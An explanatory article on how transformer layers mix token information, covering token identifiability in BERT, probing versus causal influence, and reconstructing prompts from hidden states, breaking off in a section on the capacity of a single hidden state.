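# Information mixing in transformer layers and the limits of reading input tokens from hidden states

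## What happens to a token as it passes through a transformer?

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and it has since become the usual architecture for language models. Each layer of the network mixes information from the other vectors into each vector. Researchers who want to know why a model gave a certain answer often examine these vectors one position at a time. How well the vector at the fifth position, for example, represents the fifth token depends on what the layers have done to it.

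### From text to vectors

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For every token in the vocabulary, the model stores a learned vector called an embedding. Much of the early research on this subject examined BERT, a Google model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). In BERT-Base, the smaller of its two main versions, each embedding is a list of 768 numbers.

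The embedding of "dog" is the same wherever "dog" appears, and attention by itself takes no account of word order. The model therefore adds a vector for the position. BERT also adds a vector that marks whether the token belongs to the first or the second of two passages, so the input at position $i$ is

$$x_i = \text{token}_i + \text{position}_i + \text{segment}_i$$

Even before the first layer, then, the vector holds a little more than the word.

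Each layer replaces the vector at every position with a new one of the same length. The vector for position $i$ after layer $l$ is the hidden state $h_i^l$, with $h_i^0 = x_i$. BERT-Base has 12 layers, which produce 240 hidden states for a sentence of 20 tokens.

### Inside a layer

Information crosses from one position to another in the attention heads. A head multiplies each incoming vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value: $q_i = h_iW_Q$, $k_i = h_iW_K$, $v_i = h_iW_V$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ scores how well the two match. A softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

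$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

Here $d_h$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, which is 64 in BERT-Base. The head's output at position $i$ is $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j W_O$, the weighted sum of the values multiplied by another learned matrix, $W_O$.

BERT-Base runs 12 heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices and attention weights. Vaswani and colleagues described concatenating the heads' outputs and multiplying the result by one large matrix. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use an equivalent form that is easier to trace. They split the large matrix into one piece per head, multiply each head's output by its piece, and sum the results to get the layer's attention output.

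The residual connection then adds the incoming vector, unchanged, to that sum. Without it, a position would keep its own earlier content only to the extent that its attention heads gave weight to that same position.

Next comes the feed-forward step, a small two-layer network. In the original design it computes

$$\text{FFN}(z) = \max(0,\, zW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$$

and a second residual connection adds the result to the vector $z$ that went in. The model applies this function to each position separately, with the same weights everywhere, so it can rework what a position already holds but cannot fetch anything from elsewhere.

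Normalisation keeps the vectors at a manageable scale. It subtracts the mean $m$ of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $s$, and applies a learned scale and shift:

$$\text{LN}(y) = \frac{y - m(y)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

The original transformer normalises after each residual addition. Ferrando and colleagues note that modern models normalise before each step instead. Some models, such as Meta's Llama 2, also don't subtract the mean. In all these variants, normalisation works within a single position.

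Leaving normalisation aside, the whole layer comes down to an addition. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) writes it, in slightly different symbols, as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + \sum_j a_i^{lj} + m_i^l$$

where $a_i^{lj}$ is the output of head $j$ and $m_i^l$ that of the feed-forward step. Apply this layer after layer and the last hidden state turns out to be the input vector $x_i$ plus everything that any head or feed-forward step has added at that position. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, that makes 156 further terms. The original word is still in the sum, in other words, but nothing guarantees that it is easy to see there. Later terms can be much longer vectors, and they can point the opposite way and cancel part of it.

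### Encoders and decoders

Transformers come in two main forms, which differ in which positions a head may draw on. (The original translation model joined one of each.)

BERT is an encoder, so every position can draw on every other, to the left and to the right. For its main training task, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and had the model predict the originals from the surrounding text. They also put a special classification token, CLS, in front of every input. To classify texts, one feeds the final hidden state of the CLS position into a small classifier and trains the whole model a little further. CLS doesn't stand for a word, so whatever its final state holds about a particular text reached it through attention. This makes it the clearest example of a vector that can't be read as the token at its own position.

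GPT models are decoders, so each position can draw only on itself and the positions before it. The model enforces this by setting the attention scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. The first token therefore receives nothing from the rest of the text, while the last position can draw on all of it. To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final hidden state at the last position by a matrix with one column per vocabulary item and applies a softmax to the resulting scores.

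Training pushes a decoder's final vector at position $i$ towards a good guess about token $i+1$, so the vector is a rather odd stand-in for token $i$. BERT's final vector is a more natural stand-in for the token at its position. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) points out that BERT's training also includes positions where the correct output is the input token, so on ordinary text the model behaves rather like one trained to reproduce its input.

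### One attention step in numbers

Suppose a single head is updating the third token of a three-token input, and the dot products of that token's query with the three keys, divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$, are 0, 1.1 and 0. Their exponentials are 1, about 3, and 1, which sum to about 5. The attention weights are therefore about (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), so the third position draws most heavily on the second.

The residual connection now brings back the third token's own vector. If attention output and residual vector count equally, half of the new vector comes from the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and half from (0, 0, 1), since the residual connection carries only the third token:

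| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Residual connection | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal average | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The head gave the second token three times as much weight as the third, yet the third token still supplies 60% of its own new vector. The next layer mixes the vectors again, but its inputs are already blends.

The equal average comes from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020). They write the attention step as $h + Ah = (A + I)h$, where $A$ is the table of attention weights and $I$ is the identity matrix, and rescale so that the shares add up to 1, which gives $0.5A + 0.5I$. They warn that this kind of calculation makes many simplifying assumptions. An important one here is that it leaves out the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$. A head multiplies each token vector by these matrices before averaging, which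 can stretch, shrink or turn the vector, whereas the residual connection leaves its vector unchanged.

Suppose the transformed vectors are a quarter as long as the vector on the residual connection. If lengths add, the three tokens contribute 0.05, 0.15 and 1.05, or 4%, 12% and 84% of the total. The other two tokens' joint share has fallen from 40% to 16%, even though the attention weights have not changed.

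Kobayashi and colleagues split the output of each attention step in BERT-Base, including normalisation, into a part from the position itself and a part from all the others, and compared the lengths of the two parts. On Wikipedia text, the other positions accounted for 18.8% of the combined length on average, with a range of 1.3% to 61.3%. Weighting attention and the residual connection equally would have given 48.6%, and using attention weights alone would have given 97.1%. The average is low mainly because the residual vectors are much longer than the vectors attention adds to them.

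The 18.8% covers only one attention step, and BERT-Base has twelve in a row, so the figure doesn't show that BERT hardly mixes its inputs. Kobayashi and colleagues also left out the feed-forward step, which is harder to divide up because it is not linear. Its output for a blend of words is not the sum of its outputs for each word.

### The assumption that a position is its word

Much research has assumed that the vector at position $i$ still represents word $i$ after several layers. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) identifies three practices in the literature that rely on this assumption without justification.

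The most familiar picture of attention shows a sentence twice, with lines linking the words in one copy to the words in the other, and thicker lines for larger attention weights. Brunner and colleagues count the original transformer paper and the BERT paper among their examples of this practice. Linking words this way is reasonable in the first layer, but in higher layers the weights connect hidden states, each of which is already a mixture of several words.

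Some researchers also add up the attention a position receives over several layers or heads, and use the total as a score for the word at that position. But the position may hold a different mixture in each layer. A weight of 0.6 on position 2 in the first layer is attention to the second word, while the same weight in the tenth layer is attention to whatever position 2 holds by then. It is unclear what the sum of the two weights would measure.

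In the remaining practice, probing, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a hidden state. Brunner and colleagues object that such studies do not take into account how much of the word is still in the vector. A probe's success at position $i$ may not show that the model represents that property of word $i$ there, because some of the success could come from information that attention brought in from neighbouring words. For example, a preceding "the" is a strong hint that a noun will follow.

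The assumption has some basis. The residual connection carries each position's earlier state forward, and Brunner and colleagues could still identify most tokens from BERT's last layer, although they also found heavy mixing in the model.

### Recoverable, contributing, influential

The two findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Researchers can ask whether a token is recoverable from a hidden state, how much it contributed to that state, or whether it influenced the model's output. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

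A token is recoverable if some decoder can determine it from the hidden state. Researchers usually train a separate decoder to do this, so its success shows that the hidden state contains the information but not whether the transformer uses it.

A token's contribution to a hidden state is the share of it that a given measure assigns to the token. The percentage means little without the measure, because different measures give 97.1%, 48.6% and 18.8% for BERT-Base.

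To find out what influences a model's output, one has to change something and see whether the output changes. The simplest version deletes token $i$ and takes the difference $f_w(x) - f_w(x_{-i})$, in the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, where $f_w$ is the score or probability that the model gives to an output $w$. One can also replace a word. Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer to predict whether a sentence's missing verb should be singular or plural, and in one sentence about an "article on … large systems", changing "article" to "articles" flipped the prediction. Researchers can also intervene inside the model by overwriting a hidden state with one from another input, which is called activation patching.

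The size of a word's contribution to a vector is not a reliable measure of its influence, because later layers may not use the part that the word supplied, and even a small contribution from a word like "not" can be decisive.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that probing measures whether information is available in a hidden state, not whether the model causally uses it.

 

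*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues with making the point explicit in 2021. They used amnesic probing, which deletes from the hidden state the information that a probe relies on, then checks whether the model behaves differently. They found that a probe's performance was a poor guide to how much the information mattered.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines cases where a language model had to pick the right value from a set of candidates and picked a wrong one. In one test condition, a linear probe on the final layer's hidden state still found the correct answer in 73.9% of these failures, about 37 times the rate expected by chance.

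A hidden state can also affect the output even when probes find little information in it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines transformers that count objects in images, where the tokens are image patches. In the middle layers, probes found little information about the count in the patches that showed the objects, yet overwriting those hidden states flipped the model's answer. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the same patches, but overwriting them no longer affected the prediction. Patching shows that a hidden state matters to the output, but not whether the state carries the count itself or an intermediate signal that later layers use to compute it.

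## Can a word be read back from the hidden state at its own position?

In BERT, a word can usually be read back from the hidden state at its own position. Brunner and colleagues trained a simple decoder on the last layer of BERT-Base, and it identified the input token at the same position for 93% of the hidden states. However, the decoder chose only among the tokens of the same input, and information about position may have helped it. Tests that search the whole vocabulary or use no trained decoder have had more mixed results.

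### The token identifiability test

Brunner and colleagues tried to find the input vector $x_i$ from the hidden state $h_i^l$ in two steps. First, a learned function $\hat{g}_l$, with a separate version for each layer, turns the hidden state into a guess at the input vector. Then a nearest-neighbour lookup compares the guess with the vectors of all the tokens in the same input and picks the closest:

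$$\hat{c}_l(h_i^l) = \underset{x_j}{\arg\min}\; \text{dist}\big(\hat{g}_l(h_i^l),\, x_j\big)$$

A hidden state counts as identifiable if the lookup picks $x_i$. The token identifiability rate is the percentage of hidden states that are identifiable.

Brunner and colleagues ran BERT on the 408 sentence pairs in the development set of the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), which contain 21,723 tokens, and saved the hidden states of every layer. They give the average length of a pair as 58 tokens, although 21,723 divided by 408 is about 53. With an average of 58, random guessing would succeed 1.7% of the time.

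They tried a linear map, which is a 768 × 768 matrix of learned numbers, and a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They trained both to bring the guess close to the true input vector, using either L2 distance, which is straight-line distance, or cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. In each of ten rounds of cross-validation, they used 70% of the data for training, 15% for deciding when to stop training and 15% for testing. No sentence appeared in more than one part. As a baseline, they looked up the hidden state itself, without a learned function.

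### What the decoder recovered

The untrained baseline did well up to about layer 4, so in the early layers a hidden state mostly stays closer to its own input vector than to any other in the input. The baseline's success rate then fell steadily with depth. The linear map with cosine distance still identified 93% of tokens at layer 12, and the larger network did about equally well. So the later hidden states still contain most of the information the baseline misses, and a single matrix, the same for every word, is enough to recover it.

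Cosine distance gave better results than L2 distance. The larger network, apparently in its L2 version, reached 82% at layer 11, and the last tenth of the training data had added only one point. A two-dimensional example shows why the choice of distance can matter. Two tokens have the input vectors (3, 4) and (8, 6), and a hidden state that started as (3, 4) has doubled in length to (6, 8). Its L2 distance is 5 from its own token and only 2.8 from the other, so the lookup returns the wrong token. Its angle hasn't changed, so cosine distance gives the right one. Brunner and colleagues conjecture that BERT keeps most of a token's identity in the angle of its vector, and they also found that single layers change the angles less than the lengths.

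They then applied maps trained on one layer to the hidden states of other layers. A map trained on layer 1 fell below 70% at layers 11 and 12. A map trained on layer 12 reached 94% there, and its rate rose almost steadily as they applied it to earlier layers. Because of the residual connection, the features that the layer-12 map relies on have probably been in the vector since the start, whereas a map trained on layer 1 can use features that later layers overwrite.

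Maps trained on layer 11 worked surprisingly badly on layer 12. Brunner and colleagues suspect the cause is BERT's second training task, judging whether one sentence follows another. This task uses only the CLS position of the last layer, so it doesn't encourage the other positions to keep their tokens. To check, they measured how well they could match tokens across the last layer alone in versions of BERT fine-tuned on two other tasks that use only CLS. Matching got much worse with L2 distance but hardly changed with cosine distance.

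The main results looked similar on two other datasets: CoLA, which consists of short single sentences, and MNLI, which consists of sentence pairs.

### Neighbouring tokens

Attention also brings information from other positions into $h_i^l$, so Brunner and colleagues tried to recover the neighbouring tokens as well. They trained the same kinds of function to guess the input vectors one, two and three places to the left or right. The functions had some success, but much less than for the token at position $i$ itself. Their success rate fell with distance from $i$ and with depth. It also differed between the left and right sides, even though BERT can attend to both.

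The fall with depth occurs even though deeper states have taken in more context. One possible reason is that a position needs some information about its neighbours, such as whether the subject is plural, but not the exact words there.

### How hard is the test?

A guess at the input vector can be quite rough and still identify the right token, because it only has to be closer to that token than to the fifty or so others in the input. If the map can recover only that the token was a city, the lookup will still find "Paris" as long as the input contains no other city. Choosing from BERT's full vocabulary of 30,000 tokens would be much harder.

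Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, searched the full vocabulary for the tokens nearest to a hidden state, but without a learned map. They used a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews and printed the results for one review. At the position of "ashamed", the nearest token was still "ashamed" at layer 9. From layer 10 it was the separator token that BERT places between sentences, and by the last layer the five nearest tokens included "2005" and "courses". In that layer, the nearest token for a long run of other positions was "scenery".

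This is consistent with the 93%. It is a single example from a model whose further training used only CLS, and Brunner and colleagues' untrained baseline also got worse in the later layers. But it shows that a word can be unrecognizable in its own last hidden state without a trained decoder.

### Word or position?

The input vector that the lookup has to find includes a position embedding. In principle, a decoder could therefore pick the right vector every time by working out the hidden state's position in the input, without identifying the word there.

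Brunner and colleagues reply by citing Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), who found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3. Tokens remain identifiable long after that, so Brunner and colleagues conclude that BERT does not rely only on position to keep track of them. That seems right, but it doesn't show that position plays no part. Some positional information remains, and a trained map may need only a little of it to choose among fifty positions.

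The experiment with neighbouring tokens provides what I would call a better argument if it were not for one complication.

Position alone can't account for the 93%. Position embeddings are the same for every input, so a decoder that can tell a hidden state comes from position 12 should find the token at position 13 almost as easily, but Brunner and colleagues recovered neighbouring tokens much less well.

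Many words occur more than once in the same input, and picking the wrong copy counts as an error in this test. MRPC pairs sentences with similar wording. In one pair that Brunner and colleagues print, about a pie business that doesn't fit a company's growth strategy, 31 of the 42 tokens have at least one duplicate. Only the position and segment embeddings distinguish the copies. A decoder that recognised every word but had no information about its position would have to guess between copies, and would get about 26 of the 42 tokens right, or 62%. A rate of 93% on inputs like this one would therefore require some information about position as well as the word.

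### Why gradient descent recovers so little

Badger (2024), in *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval*, came to a much bleaker conclusion, namely that attention loses most of the information in the input. Badger trained no decoder. The method starts with random vectors in place of the token embeddings, runs them through the model, and compares the resulting hidden states with those of the real input. Gradient descent then adjusts the vectors step by step to shrink the difference:

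$$e_{n+1} = e_n - \eta\, \nabla_{e_n} \lVert O_l(e_n) - O_l(e) \rVert_1$$

Here $e$ stands for the real embeddings, $e_n$ for the vectors after $n$ steps, $O_l$ for the hidden states at layer $l$, and $\eta$ for the step size. After 500 steps, Badger converts the vectors back into tokens with a pseudo-inverse of the embedding matrix (the closest equivalent of an inverse for a non-square matrix) and counts the positions where the token is wrong.

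This procedure recovered little or none of the input from the last layer of small eight-layer Llama-style transformers. Training the models on a collection of simple stories improved recovery somewhat. The same procedure worked almost perfectly on untrained masked mixers, Badger's design that replaces attention with learned but fixed weights between positions.

Several differences could explain the disagreement with Brunner and colleagues. They trained their map on thousands of hidden states labelled with the correct answers, and their lookup could only return tokens from the input. Badger's search used no training examples and could return any token in the vocabulary. The models also differ in size, training and direction of attention. One difference made the task easier for Badger's search, which could use the hidden states at all positions together.

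A search of this kind can fail even when the hidden states contain the answer. Gradient descent adjusts vectors that don't have to match the embeddings of real tokens, so the search may settle on vectors that produce nearly the right hidden states but convert to the wrong words. Badger compares the remaining difference with the effect of slight noise in the input. This comparison can reveal a search that stopped too early, but it can't rule out one that settled on the wrong vectors.

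Later work on GPT-2 small, a decoder from 2019, shows that recovery depends heavily on the procedure. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) also used gradient descent on the last layer, but they recovered the tokens one at a time from left to right. After each search, they ran the nearest real tokens through the model to find which one reproduced the hidden state. They recovered about 14% of ten-token prompts without an error using 250 steps per token, and about 84% using 2,000 steps. When they also checked up to 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000, they recovered 97.5%.

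Most of their errors were on very common tokens such as "the" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close to many others. This suggests that Badger's 500 steps and direct conversion to tokens may have missed information that was there, though Słowikowski and Majewski did not test Badger's models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reconstructs whole prompts exactly from the hidden states at all positions of one layer.

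### Tests on decoders

The high rate at BERT's last layer may not carry over to decoders, which may keep less of the input token. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) estimates mutual information, which measures how much a hidden state reduces uncertainty about the input token. This information declined with depth in a model trained to predict the next token. It also declined in a model trained the way BERT is, but recovered in the top two layers.

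No one appears to have published a repeat of Brunner and colleagues' exact test on a decoder from 2025 or 2026. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) ran a harder version on two slightly older decoders, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained linear probes to identify the current token, the next one and each of the previous three from vocabularies of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy on both the current and preceding tokens fell abruptly at the ends of names and multi-token words, but not at other positions.

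In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) report the closest match on newer models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Like Brunner and colleagues, they trained a linear map for each layer and compared its output with input embeddings by cosine similarity. They used every token in the vocabulary as a candidate, and the embeddings had no position vector added, so a decoder could not succeed by finding the position alone.

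Probe accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle of the network. It partly recovered in later layers, then dropped again near the end. Rizwan and colleagues used only linear maps, so the middle layers may still hold the token in a form that a more complex decoder could read. An appendix describes the training data as shifted by one token, as for next-token prediction, which seems inconsistent with a test of recovering the current token. However, high accuracy in the earliest layers would be expected if the probes did target the current token.

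## Can the whole prompt be reconstructed from hidden states?

A decoder's whole prompt can be reconstructed from the hidden states at every position of some layer, provided one also has the model's weights. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues recovered every test prompt exactly this way in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They also proved, under idealised assumptions, that the hidden state at the last position alone identifies the prompt. But they give no practical way to reconstruct the prompt from that single vector, and a vector stored with finite precision can't distinguish all long prompts.

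They posted the paper in October 2025, and the published version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

### The theorem

A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Some parts of a transformer are clearly not injective. Normalisation, for example, gives practically the same result for a vector and its double, so people have often assumed that transformers lose information about their input.

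Nikolaou and colleagues instead consider the whole model as a map from prompts to hidden states. Prompts have a maximum length and use tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many of them. Normalisation maps a vector and its double to the same output, but this doesn't matter if no two prompts produce such a pair.

Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last layer's hidden state at the final position when a model with parameters $\theta$ reads prompt $s$. Draw the initial parameters at random from any distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and train the model for any finite number $T$ of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

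$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for every pair of prompts. The probability refers to the random draw of the initial parameters. One could build a model with collisions by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding, but random initialisation followed by training has no chance of producing one.

A decoder's hidden state at position $t$ depends only on the first $t$ tokens, so the theorem also applies to the prompt cut off at that point, and the state identifies all $t$ tokens. This is a much stronger result than the lookup on BERT, which found only the token at the same position. However, the proof covers only decoders, which excludes BERT.

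The result is also about hidden states, not answers. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Lozeve recalls that thousands of people on X posted ChatGPT screenshots that supposedly disproved the result. Many prompts lead to the answer "yes", but their hidden states can still differ. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from hidden states to next-token probabilities under the same assumptions. Two prompts that both lead to "yes" would then still give slightly different probabilities across the vocabulary.

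### How the proof works

Take two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, and treat the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the parameters:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The prompts collide wherever $h(\theta) = 0$.

The proof relies on $h$ being real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions, and their quotients if the denominator is never zero. Attention, normalisation and smooth activation functions such as GELU are built from these pieces. The function $\max(0, z)$ in the original transformer is not real-analytic because it has a corner at zero, but most recent models use smooth functions.

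A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is a set with no volume. Suppose a model had two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its hidden states for two prompts were the single numbers $a^2$ and $b$. The two prompts would have the same hidden state only on the curve $b = a^2$. A curve has no area, so values of $a$ and $b$ drawn at random from the plane land on it with probability zero.

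One parameter setting that gives the two prompts different states is enough to show that $h$ is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, Nikolaou and colleagues choose parameters that make the final state just the token embedding plus the position embedding. If the prompts differ earlier, they set one attention head so that the last position draws almost entirely on the first token that differs. The two prompts therefore collide only on a set of parameter settings with no volume. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of sets with no volume also has no volume.

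Training might still move the parameters into this set. A gradient descent step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. If the loss were $\theta^2/2$ and the step size 1, a single step would send every starting value to zero, so a random start would no longer help keep the parameters out of the set.

Nikolaou and colleagues rule out this kind of collapse using the Jacobian determinant of the step, which measures how much the step stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. The determinant is also real-analytic, and they find a parameter setting where it isn't zero, so it can be zero only on a set with no volume. Everywhere else, the step doesn't flatten the parameter space, so after every step the parameters still follow a distribution with a density, and the probability of a collision stays at zero. The argument also works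 when each step uses only a batch of the training data.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to every layer and to other smooth training methods, such as Adam. The extended proof still leaves out some common practices, including gradient clipping and low-precision updates.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and Python code, and compared the last-position states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted a distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at layer 1, 0.129 in the middle of the network and 0.620 at the last layer.

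These distances are hard to interpret without knowing how long the vectors are. Von Strauss ran similar tests on Llama and Qwen models and found that distances grow with depth largely because the vectors get longer. Relative to the average vector length, the smallest distances stayed roughly stable across layers. The rise from 0.001 to 0.620 therefore does not necessarily mean that later layers separate prompts better.

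In a more targeted test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each one, and compared the resulting states. They again found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma3-1B. They report over 343 billion comparisons per model. That figure fits Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, but GPT-2's vocabulary is about a fifth as large and would give only about 13 billion.

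Lozeve regards the collision search as a sanity check rather than strong evidence, because it covers few of the possible prompts and the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. That seems fair. Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about $10^{102}$ different prompts of 20 tokens. Lozeve adds that collisions would have been surprising, since a space with thousands of dimensions has ample room to keep prompts apart.

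Von Strauss tested whether longer prompts are harder to separate, using lengths from 16 to 512 tokens. The smallest distances between hidden states, relative to vector length, remained fairly stable. But the distance between two states, divided by the number of positions where their prompts differ, tended to fall as prompts got longer. Von Strauss suggests that hidden states respond slightly less to each changed token in a long prompt.

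This measure can't really establish that, because the pairs were sampled at random from a collection of texts. Two unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so a pair of 512-token texts has about 32 times as many differences as a pair of 16-token texts. Even if the distances between states stayed the same, the ratio would fall to about a thirtieth of its value. A better test would change a single token and vary the amount of text around it.

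### Rebuilding a prompt token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues call their reconstruction algorithm SIPIT. It recovers the tokens one at a time, from left to right.

Suppose the vocabulary is the letters a, b and c, and the prompt is "ab". The first hidden state depends only on the first letter. SIPIT runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" and finds that only "a" reproduces the observed state. With the first letter known, it tries "aa", "ab" and "ac", and finds that "ab" reproduces the second state.

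Reconstructing a prompt of $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|V|$ takes at most $T|V|$ trials. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this is about a million trials, compared with about $10^{94}$ possible prompts. SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first, so it usually needs far fewer trials.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. About 90 were meaningful sentences and the rest were random tokens. SIPIT recovered every prompt exactly from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, in 28 seconds on average, although the times varied widely. Trying candidate tokens in random order also recovered every prompt, but took over an hour on average. HardPrompts, an earlier gradient-based method, recovered none.

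SIPIT recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from each of two larger models with weights rounded to 4 bits, taking about 2 minutes for Mistral-7B and about 9 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama, it tried only about 270 of the 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary per position.

Słowikowski and Majewski later ran the published SIPIT code on 100 ten-token prompts, and it recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own gradient-based method, which tests real tokens only at the end of each search, recovered 96% of the same prompts at about 31 seconds per token. Their method is useful because it lets them study where the search goes wrong.

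Słowikowski and Majewski's method recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly with its standard settings. The rate rose to 97.5% when they used more candidate tokens and doubled the number of gradient steps. They credit the rise to the additional candidates, but more steps alone also raised the rate, so both changes probably helped.

The method's frequent errors on function words such as "the" and "of" may partly reflect how common those words are. Of the 542 tokens that the standard settings got wrong, 417 began with a space, which in GPT-2's vocabulary marks the start of a word. But this is a count rather than an error rate. Most tokens in ordinary text begin with a space, so they would make up most of the errors even if every token were equally hard to recover. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the errors to the crowded embeddings of common words, and therefore suggest that random strings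 such as passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary language.

Their method can also detect its own mistakes without the original text. When a recovered token is right, running the model on it reproduces the observed hidden state almost perfectly. A wrong token produces a mismatch that is visible immediately and carries over to later positions. By the end of a prompt, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones.

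Anyone who stores or transmits the hidden states of a prompt should therefore protect them as carefully as the text. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that the same data-protection obligations should apply to both.

### Recovery from the final state alone

SIPIT needs the model's weights, because it runs the model on each candidate, and it needs the hidden states at all positions. With only the final state of "ab", one could not confirm the first letter separately and would have to try all nine two-letter prompts. For 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, the same search would cover about $10^{94}$ prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the final state is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm to future work.

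Some later papers do not account for this. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, defines the hidden state as the one at the last position, then describes SIPIT as reconstructing the prompt from it in time proportional to the prompt's length. The original SIPIT paper contains no such algorithm.

A single state is enough to check a guess, though. An attacker with a list of possible prompts can run the model on each one and see which state matches best. Bell's main experiments test this kind of attack, with up to 50,000 wrong prompts among the candidates. This is much easier than reconstruction because the right prompt is already on the list.

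*Rep2Text* (2025) describes an attempt to reconstruct the text from the last-position state. A trained adapter converts the state into input vectors for a second language model, which then generates the reconstruction. This approach can produce approximate text without trying every prompt. But the second model has also learned which words tend to follow one another, so it may fill gaps with plausible guesses, and a correct word in the reconstruction doesn't prove that the word was readable from the state.

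### Rounding can merge states

The theorem treats hidden states and parameters as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers store them with a limited number of bits. Many deployed models also use quantization, which rounds numbers to a small set of values to save memory. The effect on collisions depends on which numbers are rounded.

Nikolaou and colleagues quantized the weights of several models to 4 and 8 bits and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance at the last layer rose from 1.274 to 2.281 with 4-bit weights. (The 1.274 conflicts with the 0.620 they give for the same layer elsewhere in the paper.) These results aren't very surprising, because rounding the weights produces a slightly different model that can still compute finely graded hidden states.

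von Strauss rounded the hidden states themselves. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rounding every number in the last-position states to 8 bits caused no collisions. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers.

A simple bound explains when rounding is safe. If the allowed values are a distance $\delta$ apart, rounding moves each number by at most $\delta/2$, and so moves a vector of $d$ numbers by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Two states at distance $m$ can't meet as long as each moves by less than $m/2$. Rounding therefore causes no collisions if

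$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Llama-3.1-8B has $d = 4{,}096$, so $\sqrt{d} = 64$. With a smallest distance of 0.620, any spacing below about 0.0097 is safe. A wider spacing may also be safe, because this is a worst-case bound.

The 4-bit test used rather harsh rounding. Von Strauss set one spacing for each layer, based on the largest number in any hidden state there. If that number were 75, the spacing would be 10, and every number between −5 and 5 would become zero. Von Strauss acknowledges that a more careful choice of scale could reduce the distortion. The 1,713 collisions therefore show that coarse rounding can destroy injectivity, but not how often collisions would occur in a well-designed 4-bit system.

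### How much can one state hold?

Even without further rounding, one hidden state has a limited capacity. A state of Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, a common precision for running such models, it holds

$$4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536 \text{ bits}$$

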